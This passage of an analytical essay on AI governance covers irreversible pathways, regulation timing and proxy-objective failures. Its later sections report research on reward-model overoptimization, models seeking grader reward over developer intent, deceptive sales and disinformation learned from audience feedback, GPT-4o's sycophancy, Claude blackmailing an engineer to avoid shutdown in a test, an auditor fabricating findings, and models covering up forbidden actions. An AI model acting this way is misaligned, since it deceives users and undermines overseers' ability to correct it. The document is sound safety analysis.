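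| Difficult to reverse (6) | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change |
| Reversible (4) | Subversion of chip monitoring; influence of AI companies; refusal by states to accept verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

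Creating a dangerous model is the clearest example of a step that governments could hardly undo. Suppose a company trains one, and its government then decides that nobody should have it. One of the largest openly available models takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training spreads many copies across different chips and saves more along the way. Even if the government deleted every copy, it could not prove this to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. From then on, the agreement would have to cover the use of AI as well as training, down to the smallest cluster that could run the model.

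This is a cliff because a single training run can make a whole type of remedy inadequate. Governments could regain part of their lost influence if someone invented a reliable way to verify deletion, as long as nobody had already copied the model in secret.

Progress in training methods is more gradual, but nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient method once they know it. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that governments can reliably find any cluster of more than 100. The requirement has to fall by a factor of 1,000 before the model fits into a cluster they might miss. That would take a little over six years at the slowest of these rates and about 20 months at the fastest. Governments could respond by searching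 for smaller clusters, but this would make inspections more intrusive and expensive.

Barnett rates *societal dependence* among the pathways that are difficult to reverse, citing Kulveit and colleagues in support. As AI becomes part of the economy, armed forces and daily life, people will see the drawbacks of restraint more easily than its benefits. Investors will have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI keeps improving. People may support further development because AI has helped find new medicines, or because they have grown attached to an AI companion. Barnett notes that job losses and criminal uses of AI could push opinion the other way.

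Dependence would do less damage to Barnett's plan than to the remedies in the slow failure stories. His agreement stops the training of more dangerous systems but lets people keep using the ones they have, on the assumption that these are not catastrophically dangerous, so the insurers could keep their claims software. This makes the agreement easier to accept and probably gives governments more time than they would have if they needed to switch everything off. But the agreement would do nothing for the patients, because a slow failure caused by systems already in use could continue even if the limit on training were perfectly enforced.

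Barnett thinks that states' refusal to accept verification is reversible. No major power is likely to let a rival's inspectors into sensitive data centres at present. But the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep mistrust. Leaders might do the same for AI if they came to think that the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

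This is a problem for premise 1, because influence could grow with time in this case. Governments need both the capacity and the will to restrain AI. Their capacity is fairly good now, since a few factories make almost all advanced AI chips and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but their will is weak. If alarm about AI rises while capacity declines, governments may have more real influence in a few years than today, for a while at least.

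They could not rely on that, because the failures that Barnett calls reversible can cause irreversible ones. In his chart of how the pathways affect one another, eight of the other 14 can lead directly to the creation of a dangerous model. Two of those eight, subversion of chip monitoring and refusal of verification, are reversible. A government that rejects inspections in 2027 can change its mind in 2029, but that will achieve much less if somebody trains a dangerous model in 2028.

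### What drives the loss

The ratings are Barnett's own judgement. He gives reasons for many of them, but he sets no measurable boundary between "difficult" and "almost impossible", and another analyst could easily group several pathways differently. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to the development of more advanced AI, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on the technical requirements for halting dangerous AI activities. This could bias him in either direction, since someone who wants a halt has reason to describe the opportunity for one as closing but also as still open.

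The ratings for published techniques and released models look better supported than the political ones. Even people who dislike the idea of a halt would find it hard to dispute that people cannot unlearn a published technique or recall a model that thousands have downloaded. Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, but his chart shows it growing worse as society becomes more dependent on AI, and he considers that dependence difficult to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues would probably say that the influence and the dependence will strengthen each other until neither is reversible.

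If the more reliable ratings are roughly right, premise 1 overstates the role of adoption. The five pathways that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse all concern the research, development and release of AI. None of them requires hospitals, insurers or armies to have adopted AI. A laboratory could develop a dangerous model while people still did most of the work in the economy, and limiting training would then be a much less effective way to restrain AI. Adoption contributes indirectly, since paying customers finance the research. But a government that tracked only how fast AI was spreading through the economy could miss the losses that are hardest to reverse.

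Adoption matters much more for the ability to go back to doing things without AI. People lose this ability in the insurance example, and in the parts of Christiano's and Critch's stories where automated systems become too necessary to stop. People can therefore lose at least two kinds of influence, at different speeds. A country that is slow to adopt AI might keep its adjusters, doctors and civil servants for decades and still have no say over what laboratories elsewhere develop.

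### Deadlines that nobody can see

Barnett concludes that there are no reliable indicators that a point of no return is approaching. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, how to predict a model's abilities before training it, or how to measure whether a system could develop dangerous successors on its own. Governments may learn where a threshold was only after passing it. He therefore advises them to act early and keep their options open.

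The claim that no one can see a threshold coming reflects how poorly people understand AI development at present, and better measurement could make it less true. If the claim holds, no one can be sure that a threshold still lies ahead, a problem that the advice to act early passes over. Barnett defines a catastrophically dangerous model broadly, including any model that someone could modify to help substantially in developing a more harmful one. He warns that a company without outside oversight might train and release a dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

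An invisible cliff also changes how people should plan. Suppose governments will lose the option of restraint in one of the next ten years, with each year equally likely. A remedy that is ready in three years has a 70 percent chance of arriving in time, and one that is ready in five years has a 50 percent chance. Each year of delay, whether the first or the fourth, lowers the chance by ten percentage points. Although the cliff in this example is real, it looks to planners just like the steady decline that has no deadline.

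## Acting early or waiting to learn more

Starting early helps only if premise 4 is true and people already know enough to build the right remedies. A government that spends three years on the wrong remedy may even leave behind a law that gets in the way of a better remedy.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow". In year one of the insurance example, the regulator could have forbidden insurers to train their systems on complaint counts, but she had no untreated patients to cite as evidence of harm. By year eight she could cite such patients, but hospitals had come to depend on the software.

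Many writers cite this dilemma, but *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that few engage with Collingridge's answer. He advised people to favour decisions they can correct later, rather than rely on better forecasts. He judged a decision partly by its *control cost*, the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken. When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because people lose less by abandoning them.

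Collingridge also listed features that make a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects may be cheaper to run while they work, but correcting them is slow and expensive when they turn out to be mistakes. Twenty regional claims systems would probably cost more than one national system, but the regulator could replace one that failed while the others kept running.

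People's expectations can also make a technology harder to abandon. Collingridge described energy planners who built extra power stations in case demand grew. Consumers then used more energy because it was plentiful, which seemed to prove the planners right. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loop for AI, in which students stop training for work they expect machines to take over.

Collingridge's answer is weakest on competition and unequal power, where the slow failure stories are most worrying. He recognised that competition between firms or states narrows the range of options, because rivals improve the established design and stop exploring alternatives. For example, an insurer that keeps a second claims system in reserve has to pay for it, so a rival without one can charge less. Genus and Stirling also criticise him for not explaining how the people a technology affects could gain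 influence over those who are more powerful.

The dilemma applies to laws too. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) suggests thinking of regulation as a technology, with benefits and risks of its own. Legislators can easily rewrite a law while it is a draft, but they don't yet know how it will work. By the time they do, firms may have built their businesses around the law, which makes it harder to change.

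### The value of keeping an option open

Economists have worked out when it is worth waiting to learn more. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and work by Claude Henry examined choices that people cannot undo, such as building on wild land.

Suppose that developing a valley brings a gain of 10 if the wild valley turns out to have little value, and a loss of 8 if it turns out to be precious. If the two cases are equally likely, developing it now brings an average gain of 1, so a simple comparison of gains and losses favours development. But if the owner can wait and find out which case is true, she will develop it only in the good case, for an average gain of 5. If she develops it now, she gives up that option for an average gain of only 1.

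Economists call this reason for delay the *irreversibility effect*. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002) that the original result requires that the benefits are uncertain, that people cannot undo the investment, and that they may learn more by waiting. If the valley's owner would learn nothing by waiting, she might as well build now. The original result covered only all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise linearly, but Narain and colleagues argue that the effect holds much more widely.

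This seems to support restricting AI, since people may be unable to undo its spread, but it counts equally against restricting AI with a law that people cannot undo. Pindyck (1998) pointed out in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* that these two kinds of irreversibility work in opposite directions. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to act sooner, but a power company cannot get back the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, so there is also a reason to wait before requiring the equipment.

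Pindyck's model helps show how large these effects can be. In its simplest version, the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably, and a government can end emissions permanently at a cost it cannot recover. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would tell the government to act once the harm reached a certain level. Because of the uncertainty, it should wait until the harm reaches that level multiplied by

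γ / (γ − 1),

where γ is a number above 1 that gets smaller as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no expected trend in the harm and a volatility of 20 percent a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the harm is twice as high. With a volatility of 40 percent, it should wait until the harm is almost four times as high. But if the pollution never fades, the required level is half of what it would be if the pollution faded by 4 percent a year. That would cancel the doubling in the first case. (These inputs are illustrations, not Pindyck's own.)

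The government in this model can always act later, but in a slow failure story it may lose that ability. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the same contrast in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but acting early becomes more valuable when people learn slowly and a tipping point could arrive fast.

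### A worked example

Suppose legislators are considering two rules for AI. They know that one of them is right, but each is equally likely to be the right one. If they choose now, they gain 100 with the right rule and lose 40 with the wrong one, so on average acting now is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−40) = 30.

If they wait, they will find out which rule is right. They then gain only 80, because some harm happens in the meantime. There is also a probability q that the window closes first, in which case they gain nothing. Waiting is therefore worth

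80 × (1 − q),

which is more than 30 as long as q is below 0.625. In the notation used earlier, the window closes if U, the date after which the harm is unavoidable, arrives before the legislators have learned what they need and put the rule into effect.

So far a wrong rule has been permanent. Now suppose that legislators who choose the wrong rule manage to correct it with probability r. A corrected rule is worth 70, and an uncorrected one still costs 40. Acting early is then worth

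0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × [70r − 40(1 − r)] = 30 + 55r.

If q is 0.2, waiting is worth 64, so acting early is better when r is above about 0.62.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the result assumes that legislators care only about the average outcome, that waiting always reveals the right rule, and that the outcome is no worse than zero if the window closes. The example also assumes that legislators can still correct an early rule after the window has closed. If they can't, and q is 0.2, they would have to correct about 77 percent of the wrong rules they could still change to reach 62 percent overall.

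The value of a closed window matters even more. The slow failure stories describe a catastrophe, so zero is probably too high. If the legislators lose 100 when the window closes, waiting is worth only 44 at the same q, and acting early is better when r is above about 0.25. But this may favor early action too much, because it assumes that they still lose only 40 from an uncorrected wrong rule, meaning that even the wrong rule prevents the worst outcome.

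The example also makes premise 4 more precise. Suppose the legislators have some evidence in favour of one rule, so the odds are no longer equal. The table shows how confident they would need to be for acting early to be better than waiting, with the original payoffs and q at 0.2.

| Chance of correcting a wrong rule | Confidence needed to act early |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 74 percent |
| 50 percent | 58 percent |
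| 80 percent | 31 percent |
| 90 percent | 12 percent |

People need to know more before acting when they are less able to fix their mistakes. Legislators can reasonably act on a guess if they can almost always correct a bad rule, but they should be fairly sure first if they can never correct it.

### The case for waiting

Opponents of early AI regulation have used the option argument. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argued that regulators who wait keep the right to act later, when they know more, and that losing this flexibility is one of the downsides of a new rule. He thinks waiting is fairly safe because officials already have more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection law and the power to recall products. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*,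 Thierer (2025) proposed to a group in the US House of Representatives that lawmakers put such regulation on hold while they learn.

The strongest version comes from Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*. In the worked example's terms, they think r is low. Once a law passes, firms change their business models to fit it, and compliance staff gain an interest in keeping it. A bad law can also spread beyond the place that passed it. California's fire-safety rule for furniture fabric effectively became a national standard, and manufacturers filled furniture with potentially toxic flame retardants to meet it. People understood only later that the rule had significantly harmed people's health.

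Rules for AI can also go out of date quickly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), which argues that governments should prepare more, gives the example of a 2024 California bill that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run of its base model apparently cost less than $6 million.

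Dickinson and Frazier would rather rely on courts, which can apply old principles about negligence and defective products to new cases. Each lawsuit brings out facts that no legislator could have predicted. Relying on courts seems reasonable for many harms, but it works poorly for a slow failure. A patient could sue an insurer for refusing to cover treatment, but it is hard to see whom anyone could sue over colleges no longer training claims adjusters. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new, systemic risks may need narrow and temporary laws.

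They recommend three ways for legislators who do act to make a law easier to correct. A sunset clause makes the law expire unless legislators renew it, a sunrise clause delays it until officials can enforce it, and a retrospective review checks whether it worked. They doubt that politicians will have the patience for any of these.

In the worked example, if a wrong rule expires and nothing replaces it, the legislators get 0 instead of the 70 they would get from a corrected rule. Acting early is then worth 30 + 20r, which is at most 50, so waiting is still better when q is 0.2. A sunset clause therefore makes early action much more attractive only if someone is ready to replace the rule.

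Someone can favour waiting and still expect AI to become extremely powerful. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the policy analyst Dean Ball put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent. He still thinks most current proposals are premature and that heavy regulation could lock in worse outcomes.

By late 2026, opponents of strict rules were arguing partly about what kind of law to pass. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expected members of the incoming US Congress to want heavy-handed AI regulation, but noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. He saw this as a chance for lighter rules that still dealt with the main concerns.

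### Waiting while adoption continues

An option is valuable only if people will still be able to use it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, draws on earlier research in requiring that a real option include a credible right to act later. A company that puts off buying software can usually buy it next year. But while the insurance regulator waits, the insurers keep automating, and their decisions determine how much choice she will have later. Governments that wait to restrict AI development face the same problem as the pathways Barnett describes close.

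Rinehart responds to the claim that waiting is too risky by pointing to the legal tools regulators already have. He adds that, for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. But detection helps only if it leaves enough time for a remedy.

Waiting also doesn't guarantee that people will learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* compares a company that merely waits with one that runs a small pilot. The first keeps its flexibility but develops no new ability, while the second learns something before making the larger decision. If insurers keep their records of refused claims private, a regulator who merely waits may know little more in year seven than in year one. She could demand the records without yet deciding what to do about them.

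Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can make governments systematically neglect some risks. They point out that people called for evidence-based policy to play down the dangers of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. People who ask for evidence about AI may be sincere, but given this history, a proposal to wait until we know more needs to explain what would count as knowing enough.

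One response to deep uncertainty is *maximin*, choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this can justify regulation when a new technology creates a meaningful risk of catastrophe. In the original version of the worked example, though, maximin favours waiting, because the worst result of waiting is 0 and the worst result of acting early is −40. It favours acting early only if the loss from a closed window is greater than 40.

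So maximin cannot settle the question until people agree on which catastrophe is worst. Winter and Bullock note that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and that if democracies restrict research, authoritarian states will almost certainly continue it. Someone who fears those outcomes more than a slow loss of control could use maximin to oppose the same rule.

### Preparing without knowing the remedy

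Zvi Mowshowitz thinks gradual disempowerment will happen by default even if people solve alignment, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he writes that he doesn't know of any good proposed solutions. He objects to the measures Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A tax on AI income may be hard to apply if people earn money by following an AI system's instructions. Requiring humans to oversee important decisions will achieve little if they don't understand the decisions and expect to lose their jobs for slowing things down. And if researchers measure a loss of human influence, it is unclear what anyone should do next.

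In *A Moving Target*, Leicht admits similar doubts about AI policy in general. He is unsure whether governments should regulate models, whole systems or the laboratories that build them. He thinks such uncertainty made it harder to argue against a proposed moratorium on AI regulation, because the moratorium's opponents could not clearly describe the laws they wanted instead.

If premise 4 means that people already know which rules will prevent a slow failure, it is probably false. Mowshowitz still thinks people should work on the problem now, because some developments will be irreversible and some responses take time to prepare. He also mentions leaving the problem to aligned AI systems, but only as a fallback.

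It is easier to defend a weaker version of the premise, which is that people know enough to build some of the things almost any good rule would need. Similarly, according to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge believed that people could avoid big mistakes with a new technology even before they understood it, by studying similar decisions from the past.

Winter and Bullock develop this idea into a strategy called *radical optionality*. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI for now, while building the ability to regulate it well if that becomes necessary. Governments would require leading AI companies to report on their models, protect employees who reveal dangers, support independent testing and set up secure ways for agencies to share information. Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only after a specified event. Such rules could shorten L, but someone would still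 have to choose the right event and response in advance.

Much of this would take companies very little effort. Under a US reporting rule that the government proposed and later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent roughly one email every few months. But hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years. Winter and Bullock warn that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response.

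In the worked example, suppose the legislators spend 5 on training inspectors and drafting both rules before choosing between them. If this lowers q from 0.2 to 0.1, the value of waiting rises from 64 to 72, or to 67 after subtracting the cost. Preparation is worthwhile here if it costs less than 8.

Winter and Bullock go much further and say that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital. They think so much is at stake that even a 5 percent chance that a measure helps would justify the expense. This seems hasty, because the same reasoning would support many competing programmes, and governments would still have to choose between them because expertise is, as they describe it, scarce.

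Libertarians have a different objection, that agencies equipped to regulate AI might invent problems to regulate. Bullock (2026) compares this to giving the government a hammer and having agencies start "hallucinating nails". He admits that he can't rule out abuse, but he thinks that public demand for regulation could rise suddenly anyway, and that companies would then be better off with regulators who knew what they were doing.

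The objection has some force in the worked example. Once the legislators have trained the inspectors, they may be tempted to pick one of the two rules immediately. If the probability of this is more than about 7 percent and the rule can't be corrected later, preparing is worse than waiting. With an even chance of correcting the rule, the limit rises to about 21 percent. So the case for building capacity also depends on how easily mistakes can be fixed.

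Radical optionality is also better suited to the danger of a powerful new model than to a slow failure. If the insurance regulator read reports on what the latest models can do, she still would not know how many hospitals could handle claims without them. She would need to collect that information separately and keep some trained adjusters in reserve. The adjusters would cost far more than an occasional email, and the insurers would have a reason to complain about the expense every year that nothing went wrong.

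## Aligning proxy objectives before competition spreads them

A better objective in the original claims system would have spared the insurance regulator much of this expense. If the first insurer had trained the system on something close to patients' health, its rivals would have copied a system that mostly worked. Experiments show fairly clearly that optimising a proxy helps at first and does damage later. There is less evidence about how competition affects this, and nobody yet knows how to give a very capable system the right objective and confirm that it has been learned.

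### How a proxy helps and then harms

Companies train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, a separate AI model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. The score is a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a system is optimized more and more strongly for such a score.

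Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on those choices. Then they optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores and tracked the true reward.

One of their methods was *best-of-n* selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a question and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The true reward followed the formula

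R = d(a − bd).

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from those the model would normally give. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and it grows as the chosen answers become ones the original model would rarely have written. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For best-of-n the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.2 for the best of 10 answers and about 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The coefficient a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain.

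If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true reward peaks at d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10, while the proxy score keeps rising. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that the proxy score rises by one point for each unit of d.

| d | Proxy score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the proxy score cannot tell that anything changed at d = 5. The early gains are real, so a company that checks its system at d = 3 will correctly conclude that the proxy works.

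These values of a and b are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion answers per question. With b at 0.2, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or a d of about 3.2. They chose the formula after seeing results for at most 1,000 answers, so the larger run was a proper test of it. Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself by rewarding high-scoring answers, gave a gentler curve, d(a − b log d), but the true reward still fell eventually.

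They think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike any the proxy learned from. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training examples, the proxy will score very long answers highly, even though people stop liking them past some length. Similarly, the insurer's complaint count stopped being a good guide once the system found ways to lower it other than paying claims faster.

The experiment's results are probably too optimistic about stronger systems. Gao and colleagues say that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

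### How much optimisation a proxy can bear

The obvious remedy is to collect more human feedback before optimising. More feedback did help in the 2022 experiments, but Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one. The achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the feedback and K is the KL divergence, which is d squared. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no further benefit and risks doing harm.

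To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about any others. Even if the comparisons identified the best of those answers, its expected quality would be at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the average. This limit is 3.9 for a thousand comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much feedback raises it by less than 40 percent.

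Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons from a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results and held when they added noise to the comparisons.

Collecting a modest amount of feedback early gives most of the available benefit, but collecting enough to protect against much heavier optimisation later is very hard. Leaving constants aside, doubling the d that a proxy can bear requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. This limit applies to feedback that people collect once, before the optimisation starts, but they can also collect more during it.

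### What competition adds

A single insurer that knew the shape of the curve could stop at d = 5, where true value peaks. Suppose a rival goes on to d = 7. The rival's patients get 2.1 units of true value instead of 2.5, but its proxy score is 7 instead of 5. Employers who choose an insurer by its complaint rate will choose the rival, so the first insurer can't stop at the peak without losing their business, even if it understands the problem perfectly.

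El and Zou (2025) tried to observe something like this in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. An audience of 20 people, simulated by another AI model, chose between two messages at a time.

El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for deception and other harms.

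In the widely quoted results, a 6.3 percent gain in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation. But the sales and election figures combine different training runs. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same run, and all of these runs used text feedback. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model beat its untrained version in 55.9 percent of comparisons.

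| Task | Model | Gain | Harmful messages before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5% |

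The changes are usually in the direction El and Zou warn about, but most are small in absolute terms, and in the last row disinformation fell. They repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not. Some of the lies were also minor. One trained model invented a silicone case for a watch, and another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article said at least 78.

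Two details make the result more worrying. The training made some of the models less truthful even though they had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The gain in sales was also more than a quirk of the simulation. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 percent.

The experiment is weaker evidence about competition than its title suggests. During training, each message competed with another message from the same model, and no firm lost business or had to copy a rival. A monopolist that trained its system to please customers would probably have got the same result. So El and Zou show what kind of message wins when an audience can't check the facts. It is reasonable to infer from the curve that competition would then force honest firms to follow, but they did not test this.

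When the researchers tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task through the company's service, OpenAI blocked the job because of its political content. It had no comparable block for sales or social media. A supplier can apply a safeguard like this to all its customers at once, which no single customer could do, although anyone can still train an open model such as Llama.

### A proxy failure that took days to reverse

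In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It could validate groundless doubts, feed anger and encourage rash decisions. OpenAI said a week later that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

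OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It released the update on 25 April and on 28 April began a withdrawal that took about a day.

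In the notation used earlier, V came within days because people could see the flattery in their own conversations, without needing a doctor to compile statistics. L was about a day because OpenAI had kept the previous version and ran the model on its own computers, so it could switch everybody back by itself. U was still far off because the chatbot was only three days old, and no hospital had rebuilt its billing around it.

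None of this required OpenAI to solve the alignment problem beforehand, which counts against the strong reading. The episode fits the weak reading quite well, because the fast repair depended on OpenAI already having a working older version.

A failure that users couldn't see, or one in a model that thousands of companies had already downloaded, would have been much harder to reverse. Even OpenAI's control over its own model had limits. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. By then people had been using GPT-4o for over a year, and some had become attached to it.

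### What researchers could do by late 2026

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to recognise once people looked for it. Researchers now worry more about systems that behave well because they are being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, in which a model does what it believes its grader will reward, regardless of what its users or developers want. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 because a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even numbers.

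A reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented articles and textbooks in which graders favoured one coding style and developers favoured the opposite, and a second copy on the reverse. If the first copy then uses the style its graders favour 80 percent of the time, and the second copy uses that same style 30 percent of the time, the 50-point gap measures how far the model follows graders when they disagree with developers.

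They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed much less. They then tested honesty in the same way. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found it could not finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the job. This belief affected the early version much less.

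If a model behaves honestly because it expects a test of honesty, it passes the test, but the result is weak evidence of what it will do when nobody is grading. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a system before it spreads. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may only teach such a model more about what graders reward.

It is unclear how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, forum user vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. A single course project can't overturn the original result, which also held up when Højmark and colleagues tried their method on models deliberately trained to cheat or to please a particular authority. But vigji's result suggests that this kind of training does not automatically produce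 reward-seeking, and that differences between training runs matter.

Some theoretical work suggests which differences those might be. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, while a trick that works in one task is useless in the next. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), offer a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They aim to let developers remove the cause of a bad trait instead of suppressing the symptom, which is what they often do now.

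*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can matter whether training addresses a cause or a symptom. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted temptation, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 percent.

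They then achieved the same result with a very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. This set used about 3 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 85 million. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, where training on near-copies of the test had not helped. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehaviour went back up to 19 percent.

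This is probably the best evidence that alignment work can produce more than good test scores, but it is limited. Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out scenarios in which Claude would take catastrophic action, that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating, and that the problem of aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved.

They also found that more varied safety training improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which seems to conflict with *Physics of RL*. Both could be true if varied examples of good conduct teach a general principle, while varied tasks with automatic graders teach a general habit of pleasing graders. In that case, the outcome depends on the balance between the two, and companies are rapidly adding automatically graded tasks because they make models more capable.

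Flawed rewards are common enough that even safety researchers run into them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) wanted to train an AI auditor to find hidden bad behaviour in other models. They first rewarded it for alarming findings, then for identifying a behaviour they had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two audits of the same model, and by including harmless models so that false accusations were penalised. Because they caught the problem in the laboratory, nobody relied on the bad auditor. In Christiano's 2021 story, people add auditors with much the same fault to an economy that already depends on them.

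Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging about Anthropic's overall progress. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and his team spends much of its effort working out why. He also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes problems harder to catch by reading their reasoning. If that continues, V will get later unless researchers learn to read a model's internal activity directly.

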